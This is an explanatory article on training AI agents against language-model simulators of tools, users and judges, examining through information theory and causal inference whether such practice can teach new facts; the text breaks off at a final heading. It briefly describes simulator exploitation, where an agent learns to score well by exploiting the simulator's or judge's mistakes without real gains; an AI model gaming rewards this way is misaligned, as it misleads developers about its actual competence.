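# Training AI agents on users and environments simulated by language models: can they learn anything new about the world?

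## What is a simulated user or environment, and why is it called circular?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps. It calls software tools, runs commands or talks to a person, then reads the response and decides what to do next. Agents acquire much of this skill through practice. In simulated training, a second language model replaces the software or the person and writes the replies the agent would otherwise receive from them. This saves developers from building or connecting to real systems. Critics call the method circular because the second model, like the agent, learned about the world mainly from text. They argue that it can therefore only give the agent information that language models already contain.

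### Agents, environments and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The *environment* is whatever receives the agent's action and returns a result, such as an order database, a website, a command line or a customer. Its *state* is its condition at a given moment, such as which seats on a flight are still free, and an agent usually sees only part of it. A *transition* is one step of the interaction, consisting of the starting state, the action, the result and the new state. In their survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write the environment's behaviour as P(s′ | s, a), the probability that it moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

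An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. It is written π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the agent has done and seen so far. For an agent built on a language model, the model's weights determine the policy, and an action is a stretch of text. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

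A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model attempt the same task several times. It weights each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. If an agent succeeds in two of eight attempts, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from those attempts. The source of the rewards therefore has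 a great influence on what the agent learns to do.

### One simulated episode

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, wanted to train customer-service and office agents without building the software those agents operate. Their system, Simia, uses a language model to simulate the software instead.

The agent, acting as the airline's representative, calls a tool named get_user_details with one argument, the customer ID nina_cho_7712. At a real airline, a database would return the stored record, or an error if no such customer existed. In Simia, the call goes into the prompt of a second language model. That prompt also contains the airline's rules, the tool descriptions, the required reply format, the conversation so far, and one reference conversation, which is a finished example of similar work.

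The second model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reference conversation has no call to get_user_details, so there is no result to copy. The rules and the reservation details determine some of the record, and for the rest, the model writes, "Other fields can be filled with plausible data." It then returns a complete customer record: an email address, a home at 123 Main St in New York, a date of birth in March 1990, a credit card, regular membership and one reservation, T702LM. The simulator made up this customer, who is in no database, to match the ID the agent typed.

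In Simia's reinforcement learning, a single prompt tells OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate both the tools and the customer. If a tool call is malformed, the simulator returns an error. Otherwise, it reuses results from the reference conversation where they exist and makes up reasonable ones where they don't. It writes the customer's next message when the agent is waiting for one, and ends the conversation when the task is over. The same model then receives the transcript under a different prompt and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent should get 0 if it broke the airline's rules, even if it did what the customer asked, or if it wrote malformed tool calls. GRPO uses these rewards to update the agent's weights.

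Those changes affect the probability of the agent's own words. The agent reads the invented record rather than writing it, so the update does not train it to recite Nina Cho's birthday. The update can reinforce the habit of looking a customer up before changing a booking, if attempts with that habit score better.

No database holds the record, so the simulator must also keep its replies consistent. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which describes a recipe for training small agents on simulated tools, warns that reinforcement learning becomes unstable when the same action in the same state brings different replies. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a separate component keeps a written record of the world's state. The tool simulator receives that record with every call, and its replies must agree with it.

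### Four jobs, and a program instead of a model

In the airline episode, one language model simulated the tool, played the user and judged success. A model can also write the tasks that the agent practises on. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, used language models for all four jobs when it prepared data for its Kimi K2 model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot collected more than 3,000 descriptions of real tools and had a model generate over 20,000 more. Models then wrote tasks for these tools, each with a rubric (a list of criteria for success), and played users with different personalities. A tool simulator updated its state after every call and occasionally produced a partial failure on purpose. Finally, a model judged each run against the rubric and discarded those that failed.

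The errors differ depending on whether the language model simulates a tool, a user or a judge. A tool usually has a correct answer, so the simulator's reply can be compared with the real one, but there is no single correct thing for a person to say next. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats training agents on simulated users as separate from training them on simulated web pages and command lines. A judge's mistake does more damage than a mistaken tool reply because the judge's verdict is the agent's reward.

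Using one model for several of these jobs adds another difficulty. In *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a report on a model for business software, one frozen helper model plays the customer, emulates any tool that has no working system behind it, and scores how fully the agent resolved the customer's questions. When an answer depends on customer data, the helper may count the question as resolved only if a successful tool call supports the answer. The rule sensibly discourages bluffing, but when the tool is emulated, the helper also generates the supporting data. Koa's other kind of environment avoids this problem because it runs as ordinary deterministic software and gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent's actions reproduce the correct end state.

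A language model can also write a program that serves as the environment. Li, Jin and colleagues call environments made of code or other explicit rules *symbolic*, and those in which a neural network produces each result *neural*. For the airline, a model would write a small database once, including its customers, and get_user_details would look up Nina Cho in it. She would still be invented, but a second lookup would match the first, and a programmer could find any mistake in the code. The word *simulator* refers only to the neural case, in which a language model writes each result with no running system behind it.

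### From learned simulators to language models

Agents were practising on a model's predictions long before language models existed. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, an agent acts in the real environment and uses each transition to improve its policy and to correct a learned model of the environment. It then practises on transitions that the model generates. For "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded play in a simple video game, fitted a neural network to the recordings, trained a controller entirely inside the network's imitation of the game, and then ran it in the actual game.

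These simulators were trained from scratch on data from the environment they imitated. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard training rule, which is to choose the weights θ that maximize the sum of log p_θ(o′ | h, a) over all recorded steps, where o′ is what the environment really returned after history h and action a. The trained model can still be wrong, especially about situations that are rare in the recordings. An agent trained in the simulator may therefore perform worse in the real environment, and this drop in performance is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

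A language model can learn something about how environments respond without acting in one. As Zhu points out, its training text is full of descriptions of events, actions and consequences, so it can learn this from next-word prediction. For example, a forum post that quotes a command and the error it produced is in effect a recorded transition, though the computer's set-up is unknown and people post only what they find worth posting.

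Some developers then combine the two lines by adding interaction data. *Grounding* means using real data in a simulator's training or prompt to keep its replies close to reality. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes simulators that go through three further stages of training, with records of actions and results taken from agents' runs and raw interaction logs. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user on conversations between humans and AI assistants to predict the human's actual next message, which is Zhu's fitting rule with a person as the environment. Simia's o4-mini had only its general training and the prompt.

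### Who trains agents this way

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several forms of the practice, only some of which use reinforcement learning. Moonshot filtered its runs and used supervised fine-tuning to train Kimi K2 to imitate the successful ones. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes training data from two simulation pipelines. One sets single complex tasks and produced 161,608 examples. In the other, a simulated user refines its requests as results come in. Koa's helper instead answers the agent live during reinforcement learning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls training against a simulator "Sim RL" and training against a live system, such as a search engine or a running terminal, "Real RL".

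*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, describes mathematics dialogues in which one model, GPT-OSS-120B, played both student and teacher. Only the teacher saw the reference answer, and its messages became the user's side of the conversation. The developers kept 8.1 million of these dialogues, about 38 billion tokens (word fragments), as text for the early training of new models.

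People usually simulate for practical reasons. In its report, Moonshot lists cost, complexity, privacy and access as obstacles to building many real environments. It also acknowledges that simulation has limited *fidelity*, meaning that its results may not match those of the real system. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran actual code in isolated test environments. Li, Inan and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulator may introduce a bias relative to real deployments.

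### The objection and its two questions

The circularity objection goes further than these concessions. It holds that a simulator's reply depends only on its weights, its prompt and some random variation. The weights hold what the model absorbed from text, much of which the agent's own model has also absorbed, and the prompt holds the task materials and the agent's own words. No airline, customer or computer takes part, so the replies cannot contain new information about them, however many episodes are run. A correct reply repeats something that a language model already held. If the reply is wrong, the agent practises on the error, and a judge that is also a language model may reward it. The agent may even learn to score well by using the simulator's mistakes, with no matching gain in reality, which is called *simulator exploitation*.

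The objection applies fully only to a *closed loop*, in which the models produce every signal and no outside information about the task comes in. Neither Simia nor *K2-Horizon* is fully closed, because Simia's simulator uses rules, tool descriptions and a reference conversation that it did not write, and the *K2-Horizon* teacher has the reference answer. How much this outside information matters depends on which of two questions the objection is meant to answer.

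One question is whether the agent can learn more than it already knew. It may be able to simply because the simulator knows more. Simia set out to improve 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that, before training, scored between 13.7% and 23.8% on a benchmark of airline and retail service tasks. o4-mini averaged 63.2%, so it had much to teach them. Even when the simulator and the agent are the same model, one may have a fact that the other lacks, as the *K2-Horizon* teacher does. That teacher has the answer, but a simulator can still go wrong in that position. When the developers lowered the teacher's reasoning effort, the dialogues grew longer, and the developers did not check whether the students were making real mistakes or the teacher was failing to recognise correct solutions.

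The other question is whether the agent can learn more than the simulator knew, and a stronger simulator doesn't help with that. The answer can be no even if the answer to the first question is yes, just as a pupil can learn from a teacher who has stopped learning. Simia's agents did score higher after simulated training, but that shows only that the answer to the first question is yes. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two questions, with one side pointing to the gains and the other to the lack of a source of new information.

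*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which uses a single 8-billion-parameter model as both tool and user, argues that a weak simulator may limit the training signal "but not necessarily" the final policy. With a weather tool, for example, the paper argues that it matters less whether the simulated reply matches the day's actual weather in Seattle than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the returned fields correctly. By the same reasoning, Nina Cho's birthday can be invented, but the names and layout of the fields in her record must match the airline's real system, because the agent will encounter them again there.

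## Can an agent learn more from a simulator than the simulator knows?

For facts about the real system that appear nowhere in the simulator's weights or prompt, the critics can cite the *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing data cannot increase the information the data contain about something outside them.

### Mutual information and its ceiling

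The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X, written H(X), measures the uncertainty about it in bits. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values x. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time is easier to predict and has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The *mutual information* between X and a second quantity Y is the average drop in uncertainty about X when someone learns Y:

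I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this measure to the training of language models. In their notation, X is whatever the model ought to learn about, D is the finite data available for training, and Z is the model's weights afterwards. If training draws on no source of information about X except D, the three form a chain, X → D → Z. For such a chain the inequality is

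I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

The proof splits the information that D and Z together hold about X in two ways, as I(X;D) + I(X;Z | D) and as I(X;Z) + I(X;D | Z). The term I(X;Z | D) is what Z adds about X once D is known, and it is zero in a chain. Therefore I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D | Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;D). Random numbers used in training don't change this, because they carry no information about X.

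Simulated training needs one more piece, because the agent already has some knowledge when it starts. Let X be the behaviour of the real airline system. Let W be everything the simulator works from, meaning its weights and its prompt. Let A₀ be the agent's weights before training and A₁ its weights afterwards. If the simulator also acts as the judge, every tool call, reply and reward comes from W, the agent's own weights and chance. The inequality then becomes

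I(X;A₁) ≤ I(X;A₀) + I(X;W | A₀)

The last term is the information that the simulator has and the agent lacks. It limits how much the agent can gain, however many episodes it runs. The agent can therefore finish with more information than the simulator, but only by combining the simulator's knowledge with its own.

### A fact worth one bit

Suppose an airline's booking software either keeps or releases a passenger's seat when an agent changes the flight date. Without evidence, the two possibilities are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is true. Suppose also that the simulator's only evidence is some forum text, and that text of this sort points to the right answer 80% of the time. After reading it, the remaining uncertainty is that of an 80/20 coin, 0.72 bits, so the text holds 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about what the software does.

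The agent now changes the date in simulation a million times. If the simulator always gives the answer that its evidence favours, the first trial provides all 0.28 bits and the other 999,999 add nothing. If the simulator instead varies its replies in line with its confidence, giving the favoured answer 80% of the time, a single reply provides only about 0.1 bits. More trials then help for a while, because the agent gradually sees which answer is more common. Once it knows that, it has the full 0.28 bits, and further trials add nothing.

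An agent that counted the million replies as independent evidence would become almost certain of the favoured answer, when it should still be only 80% confident. In one case out of five, it would be almost certain of a false answer.

One real trial gives the full 1 bit, provided the software behaves consistently and reports the result correctly. An agent that has already learned everything the simulator had gains the missing 0.72 bits. Even unreliable real trials do better than simulated ones if their errors are independent. Ten such trials, each right 80% of the time, together give about 0.93 bits. Simulated trials cannot accumulate information this way because they all depend on the same forum text.

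The same thing happens when researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a question where the true average is 0.4 and the model's average is 0.6. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true value. From about 18 answers onwards it no longer does, and further answers only narrow it around 0.6. Their method uses questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers one can safely draw. They interpret this finite number as the number of real people the model is worth.

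### Closed and open loops

Taken alone, the inequality might suggest that training on generated data can never work, which is plainly false. Li, Sun and Deng resolve the conflict by asking what else enters the training process. Let S be an outside signal, such as the result of running a program, that influences which of the model's outputs training reinforces. The model now learns from D and S together, and the ceiling rises:

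I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S | D)

The added term is the information the signal adds to what the data already contain. In the airline example, D is the forum text, S is the real trial, and the added term is 0.72 bits. Li, Sun and Deng call a training process *information-open* when this term is above zero and *information-closed* when there is no such signal. If a model trains in a closed loop on its own output, each version can hold at most as much information about X as the version before it.

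In a case from their own work, they trained a judge model to decide whether responses met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one variant, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to check against, and each round of training used its own earlier verdicts. The judge accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the responses stayed the same. Its critiques still looked reasonable at every step.

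Li, Sun and Deng overstate the link when they present this as exactly what the inequality predicts. The inequality allows a closed loop to lose no information, and it doesn't determine whether a drifting judge becomes stricter or more lenient. They attribute the actual losses to finite samples and imperfect training. The end point does fit the theory, because a judge that rejects everything gives good and bad responses the same verdict and so conveys no information about them. They give no acceptance rates, so the size of the effect at each round is unknown.

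In another of their experiments, a judge scored 1,000 responses 16 times each against lists of requirements. It gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24% of the responses. Training with this judge still worked well, which they attribute to its errors pointing in different directions and cancelling out. With drift, the errors all point the same way, so they accumulate, and an agent may learn to exploit them.

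A more capable judge does not help if the text it reads lacks the information it needs. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of models that improve by adding notes to a shared memory, with a gate that accepts or rejects each note. The paper constructs two environments in which the models write the same notes with the same probabilities, but any note that reduces error in one environment increases it in the other. A gate that reads only text cannot tell the two environments apart. Suppose the error starts at 0.3, a helpful note halves it, and a harmful note moves it halfway to 1. If the gate accepts a note, the error falls to 0.15 in one environment and rises to 0.65 in the other.

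Chen and colleagues proved that with any such gate, however capable, the average error in at least one of the two environments ends no lower than it began. A gate that can observe the real effect accepts only the helpful notes, and the average error shrinks towards zero in both environments. The result applies to questions about how an outside service responds or what a changing code repository contains, but not to cases where the text itself shows whether it is right, as a complete mathematical proof does.

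Whether simulated training counts as closed depends on what we include in the system. Li, Sun and Deng include only the model being trained, so they count a fixed teacher or a frozen judge as an outside signal. By that standard Simia is open, because o4-mini gives the small agent information it lacks. If the system also includes the simulator, o4-mini, only the task materials in its prompt come from outside.

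Keeping a judge fixed doesn't guarantee new information either. A judge that is a frozen copy of the agent's starting weights can prevent the kind of drift that Li, Sun and Deng saw, and it can help the agent recover something it lost during training. But its verdicts depend only on those weights, so the added term is zero and the agent cannot rise above its starting point.

### When the simulator has more to give

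The inequality allows a small agent to learn from a stronger simulator, as Simia's agents did from o4-mini. In a newsletter post on how generated data can succeed despite the inequality, dblalock notes that when GPT-4 writes examples for a weaker model, "No information needs to be created." The information only moves from one model to the other, which is called *knowledge distillation*.

An agent can learn from a simulator that is no stronger than it overall. Gwern points out in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that developers train on different and often private data, some of which is later lost. OpenAI states that it deleted the original GPT-3's training sets, so a newer model may lack knowledge of books that GPT-3 was trained on. In each of these cases, the term I(X;W | A₀) in the agent's bound is greater than zero. The term shrinks as the agent learns what the simulator knows, and a fixed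 simulator cannot raise it again.

The newsletter post also makes the bolder claim that developers can produce unlimited training data and "aren't limited by the information processing inequality" if a model can generate samples that cover the desired range and a filter can pick out the good ones. The evidence for filtering is good. In one of the post's examples, a model that wrote its own programming puzzles solved far more of them when it trained only on solutions that worked.

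But running the code provides an outside signal, which the inequality already accounts for. Gwern calculates that a person who picks one output out of 1,024 adds at most 10 bits of information. When the filter is a language model, its choices can add only information already in that model.

### Making information usable

Mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computation could extract, but real models have limited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it.

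They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer can use. They compare the smallest average error that any predictor in V can achieve on Y with and without seeing X, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. The reduction in error from seeing X is the *usable information* from X to Y. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which obeys the data processing inequality. For any narrower family, the inequality can fail because processing X can increase usable information, as decryption does for the intercepted message.

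AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess far better than any human by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. The rules of chess fit in a short program, and they already determine the best move in every position. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would miss the point to say AlphaZero learned little, even though Shannon's theory appears to imply this. The paper proposes measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Such a learner can describe a dataset with a model plus the remaining detail, which looks random to it. The dataset's *epiplexity* is the size of the model that makes the total description shortest.

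Computation does not always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the outcome of cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly switch on or off according to a fixed rule. They ran each rule for 48 steps on 64 cells. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned the simple pattern and had nothing further to learn. Under rule 30, the results looked random, and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving with more computing power. All three programs are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run.

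This suggests that an agent in simulated training can benefit from working through the consequences of rules it already has. The airline's written policy may imply that a certain customer is owed a refund, but an untrained agent may fail to combine the three clauses that imply it. A simulator that applies the policy correctly can give the agent practice at combining them, and neither model needs a new fact.

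The comparison with chess is limited because the rules of chess decide the outcome of every move, so computation from them gives true answers. The forum text in the earlier example does not determine what the booking software does with the seat, so no amount of computation from the text can recover it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the same distinction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, writing that the conservation of information "sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method". A better search can make more of the available information accessible, but raising the ceiling requires observation, experiment or some other independent check.

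### Sharpening what a model already holds

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information by training on itself and ask why it sometimes improves anyway. They start from the observation that language models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one. A model can therefore generate many responses, score them itself and keep the best. Doing this for every question takes a lot of computation, but training the model on its chosen responses lets it produce similar ones in a single attempt. They call this *sharpening* because it concentrates the model's probability on responses it already rates highly.

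In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the model assigns to its whole response. Huang, Block and colleagues had a model write 50 responses to each question, then trained it on the most probable one. They compared the result with the original model under greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable next word. Accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose by about 19% relative to the original for the small model Phi3.5-Mini and by about 9% for Mistral-7B, though the Mistral figure has a wide margin of error. On easier arithmetic problems, Phi3.5-Mini gained less than 2%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose models and tasks that had looked promising beforehand and reported the best result reached during training.

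The models did have more to extract, since almost every model produced, among 50 responses, at least one correct answer to most questions. The difficulty was selecting the correct answer. When a model was weak at a task, its probabilities were a poor guide, and choosing from more responses sometimes lowered accuracy. In other cases the method favoured short answers, which are more probable as a whole but leave out the reasoning that leads to a correct result.

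In the airline example, sharpening makes the agent more accurate without giving it more information about the booking software. An agent that has absorbed the forum text but answers in proportion to its confidence gives the favoured answer 80% of the time and is right in 68% of cases. After sharpening, it always gives the favoured answer and is right in 80% of cases. It still has 0.28 bits of information about the software, and it can improve further only with an outside signal.

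### Models trained on their own text

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested a nearly closed loop. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training data are public. In each of three rounds, a model generated one billion tokens of text and then trained further on them. It started each text from nothing, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

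Average scores on six standard benchmarks fell modestly in every setting. After three rounds, the smaller model's average had dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The smaller model also became worse at predicting its original training text.

The researchers also had the smaller model generate three times as much text and keep only a third of it, chosen by how predictable it was to the model. After one round, the model scored between 59.5 and 59.9, so filtering at best prevented a loss. To check whether the training settings were causing the losses, they trained the same starting models on a billion tokens of real text. The smaller model improved to 60.6, and the larger one stayed at 65.3. Training on self-generated text instead lowered the scores to 59.7 and 64.5.

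Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported self-improvement works because people build outside knowledge into the process. That goes beyond their evidence, since sharpening produced gains without being given correct answers. The results probably differ because sharpening compares many answers to one question, where the most probable answer is often right, while filtering unrelated passages by predictability mostly keeps the predictable ones. The OLMo-2 experiment also had no tasks, rewards or actions, so it is good evidence about models imitating their own text but weaker evidence about agents that practise in simulation.

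A closer comparison is self-play, in which one model sets problems and another model, or another copy of the same one, solves them. *SPICE* (2025) attributes the failures of self-play without outside information to errors that build up in the invented questions and answers, and to the two sides having the same knowledge, which makes the problems simpler and more repetitive. It proposes bringing in outside information by basing each problem on a passage from a large collection of documents.

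Outside information helps only if it reaches the right part of training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) varied both the reward and the gate that decides which self-made problems enter training. A strict gate kept training stable with every reward tested, including one based only on the solver's self-consistency. Without the gate, no reward kept training stable. When the solver was rewarded for self-consistency, giving the problem-setter access to correct answers made collapse faster, because the clean problems gave the solver the quickest route to agreeing with itself on wrong answers. A positive I(X;S | D) therefore makes improvement possible but does not ensure it.

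### What the theorem settles

An agent can learn more than it already knew without violating the inequality. It can gain facts that the simulator has and the agent lacks. Even when both are the same model with the same prompt, practice can turn information that takes a lot of computation to use into a quick and reliable skill.

If neither the agent nor the simulator contains a fact about the real system, and the fact does not follow from the prompt or any other outside signal, the theorem shows that simulated practice cannot supply it. The agent may still guess correctly, but the simulation cannot confirm the guess.

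The theorem sets no such limit on skill. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by practising with a program that enforced the rules but could not play well. A language model that applies an airline's policy accurately could likewise train an agent to handle customers better than the model itself would. How much an agent can gain this way depends on how much of the task follows from information already in the models, and how much depends on details like the seat rule.

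## Is acting inside a simulator a kind of experiment?

A simulator may lack a fact that no text records, such as the airline's seat rule. Even with plenty of accurate data about a system, it may also teach an agent the wrong action, because a record of what people did and what happened next does not always show what their actions caused.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose a company's servers develop faults, half of them minor and half severe. Some faults clear on their own, and staff can also restart the server.

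| Fault | Share of all faults | Clears if left alone | Clears after a restart | How often staff restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 50% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Severe | 50% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

A restart helps with both minor and severe faults, but the company's logs record only whether staff restarted the server and whether the fault cleared. Out of 1,000 faults, staff restart the server for 50 minor and 400 severe ones. About 48 of the minor and 160 of the severe faults then clear, or 46% of the faults that got a restart. Staff leave the other 450 minor and 100 severe faults alone. Of these, 405 minor and 20 severe faults clear, or 77%, so restarting looks harmful in the logs.

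The 46% is P(cleared | restart), the share of faults that cleared when staff chose to restart. Someone deciding whether to restart needs a different number, P(cleared | do(restart)), the share that would clear if staff restarted the server for every fault. Judea Pearl's *do* notation means that someone sets the action from outside instead of letting it arise in the usual way. With equal numbers of minor and severe faults, restarting every time would clear 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%, and never restarting would clear 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%.

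Restarting therefore raises the true rate by 12.5 percentage points, although in the logs the rate is 31 points lower with a restart than without one. Severity causes the reversal because it affects both the staff's decision and the outcome, which makes it a *confounder*.

### An experiment on the simulator

If a developer trains a simulator on these logs, the training rewards accurate prediction of the recorded result, so the best simulator reproduces the frequencies in the logs. In that simulator, the fault clears 46% of the time after a restart and 77% of the time without one.

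An agent that practises in this simulator is running an experiment on the simulator itself. It can restart in some episodes and not in others, and no hidden severity influences its choice, so the comparison correctly measures how its command changes the simulator's replies. The result is the simulator's prediction about restarts, which may not be true of real servers.

Here the agent learns never to restart. It clears 77% of faults in simulation but only 55% on the real servers, where the staff were clearing 63%.

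Longer logs would not help. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, proved that when a hidden factor drives both the action and the outcome, even the best predictor of the recorded data still makes some error in predicting the effects of an agent's own actions. In the server example, that error is 21 points for restarting and 22 for leaving the fault alone. In software made of connected parts, such as a shop's payment and shipping services, a mistaken prediction about one part carries over to the next, where it can grow, shrink or cancel out.

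The usual notation for an environment, P(s′ | s, a), does not show whether someone observed the action or set it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a toy stock-control problem in which the same state and action lead to full stock with probability 0.10 in the manager's records and 0.82 when an agent sets the action.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models learn only correlations from passive text, whereas a model that takes a state and an action as input matches the effects of interventions "by construction". The server simulator is a counterexample because it takes the action as input but gets both effects wrong. The paper concedes that a world model trained only on passive data may learn spurious correlations.

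### Two companies with the same logs

A better simulator could not correct the error from these logs alone. Suppose a second company where all faults are alike, staff restart the server at random in 45% of cases, and restarting lowers the share of faults that clear from 77% to 46%. Its logs would match the first company's, but the right advice for it would be the opposite.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a system by a *structural causal model*, a set of functions that compute each variable from other variables and hidden factors, together with the probabilities of those hidden factors. To represent an intervention, they replace one function with a constant and leave the others unchanged. Such a model answers questions at three layers:

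- *Seeing*: how likely is the outcome, given that the action happened?
- *Doing*: how likely is the outcome if someone sets the action?
- *Imagining*: given what actually happened in a particular case, what would have happened under a different action?

Their causal hierarchy theorem states that answers to questions at one layer almost never determine the answers at the layer above. The gap between seeing and doing always exists, because every system has a counterpart that produces the same observational data but responds differently to actions. In one of their examples, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if no one did. The drug looked helpful because doctors had mainly prescribed it to patients with a symptom that appears only in people who naturally resist the disease.

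It follows that answering a question about doing requires some knowledge about doing. More computation can't replace that knowledge, so the kind of practice that made AlphaZero strong at chess would not reveal the effect of a restart. But Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible. Reliable assumptions about which variables influence which others can be enough to work out an effect from observations. Someone who knows a system's mechanisms can also find the effect of an action by simulating it. The theorem therefore rules out learning effects from logs alone, but language models are trained on much more than logs.

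### When the simulator gets the effect right

If the company's support tickets record severity, a simulator can learn that a restart helps with each kind of fault. It must also set the severity before the agent acts. If it makes half the faults severe at the outset, restarts clear 67.5% of them, as on the real servers. If it chooses the severity after the agent's command, a restart becomes evidence of a severe fault, since 89% of the faults that staff restarted for were severe. The simulator will then usually generate a severe fault, and the success rate falls back to 46%.

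Language models do make this error. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper deciding whether to buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 different prices. When they raised the price, the model also raised its estimates of what the shopper had last paid and what the competing product cost. As the price rose, the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, whereas about 1,000 people in a matching survey just bought less.

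The researchers then told the model that the price had been drawn at random, which reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. Adding the missing details to the prompt instead can create a new distortion. When the prompt stated the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a sharper rule than real shoppers follow.

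A simulator can also learn the correct effects of actions from logs if whoever chose the actions had no relevant information that the simulator lacks. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), for example, the agent and the simulator work from the same interaction history. An engineer may restart a server after hearing its disk grind, but an agent that sees only the command line cannot react to the noise. Simulators that learn from agents' own runs, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, therefore have an advantage over those that learn from people's accounts. Even then, the records must include everything the agent saw, and the agents must have tried each action often enough in each situation.

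Finally, the effect of an action may already be written down. People have described many experiments in trial reports, software manuals and forum posts about which fix worked. If a model reads in a manual that restarting raises the share of faults that clear from 55% to 67.5%, it learns what restarting does just by reading. A simulator that applies the manual correctly would teach the agent to restart. The agent's simulated experiment then passes on the result of a real experiment that someone else ran, so the limit from information theory still holds.

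Whether models use such reports well is a separate question. Gui and Toubia note that Hewitt and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 American studies and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, though the predicted effects were too large. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked models to identify the confounders in data from a trial of heart drugs. The models, which were much weaker than today's, did only moderately well, even though the experts' answers were in their training text.

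*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. The researchers changed one feature of a saved game, such as a civilization's treasury, ran the game on with and without the change, and asked models to predict the difference. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but their predictions of its size were poor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for always predicting no effect, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3. The models also shifted their forecasts as much for placebo changes, which had little or no relevant effect, as for real ones.

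GPT-5.6 Sol reached +0.13 when the researchers gave it tools and a manual with the game's rules and patterns from other games. Because of the game's randomness, even an ideal predictor could reach only about +0.39. So written knowledge of effects helped, but an agent that practised against most of these models would learn exaggerated effects if the models had no such help.

### What a capable agent must have learned

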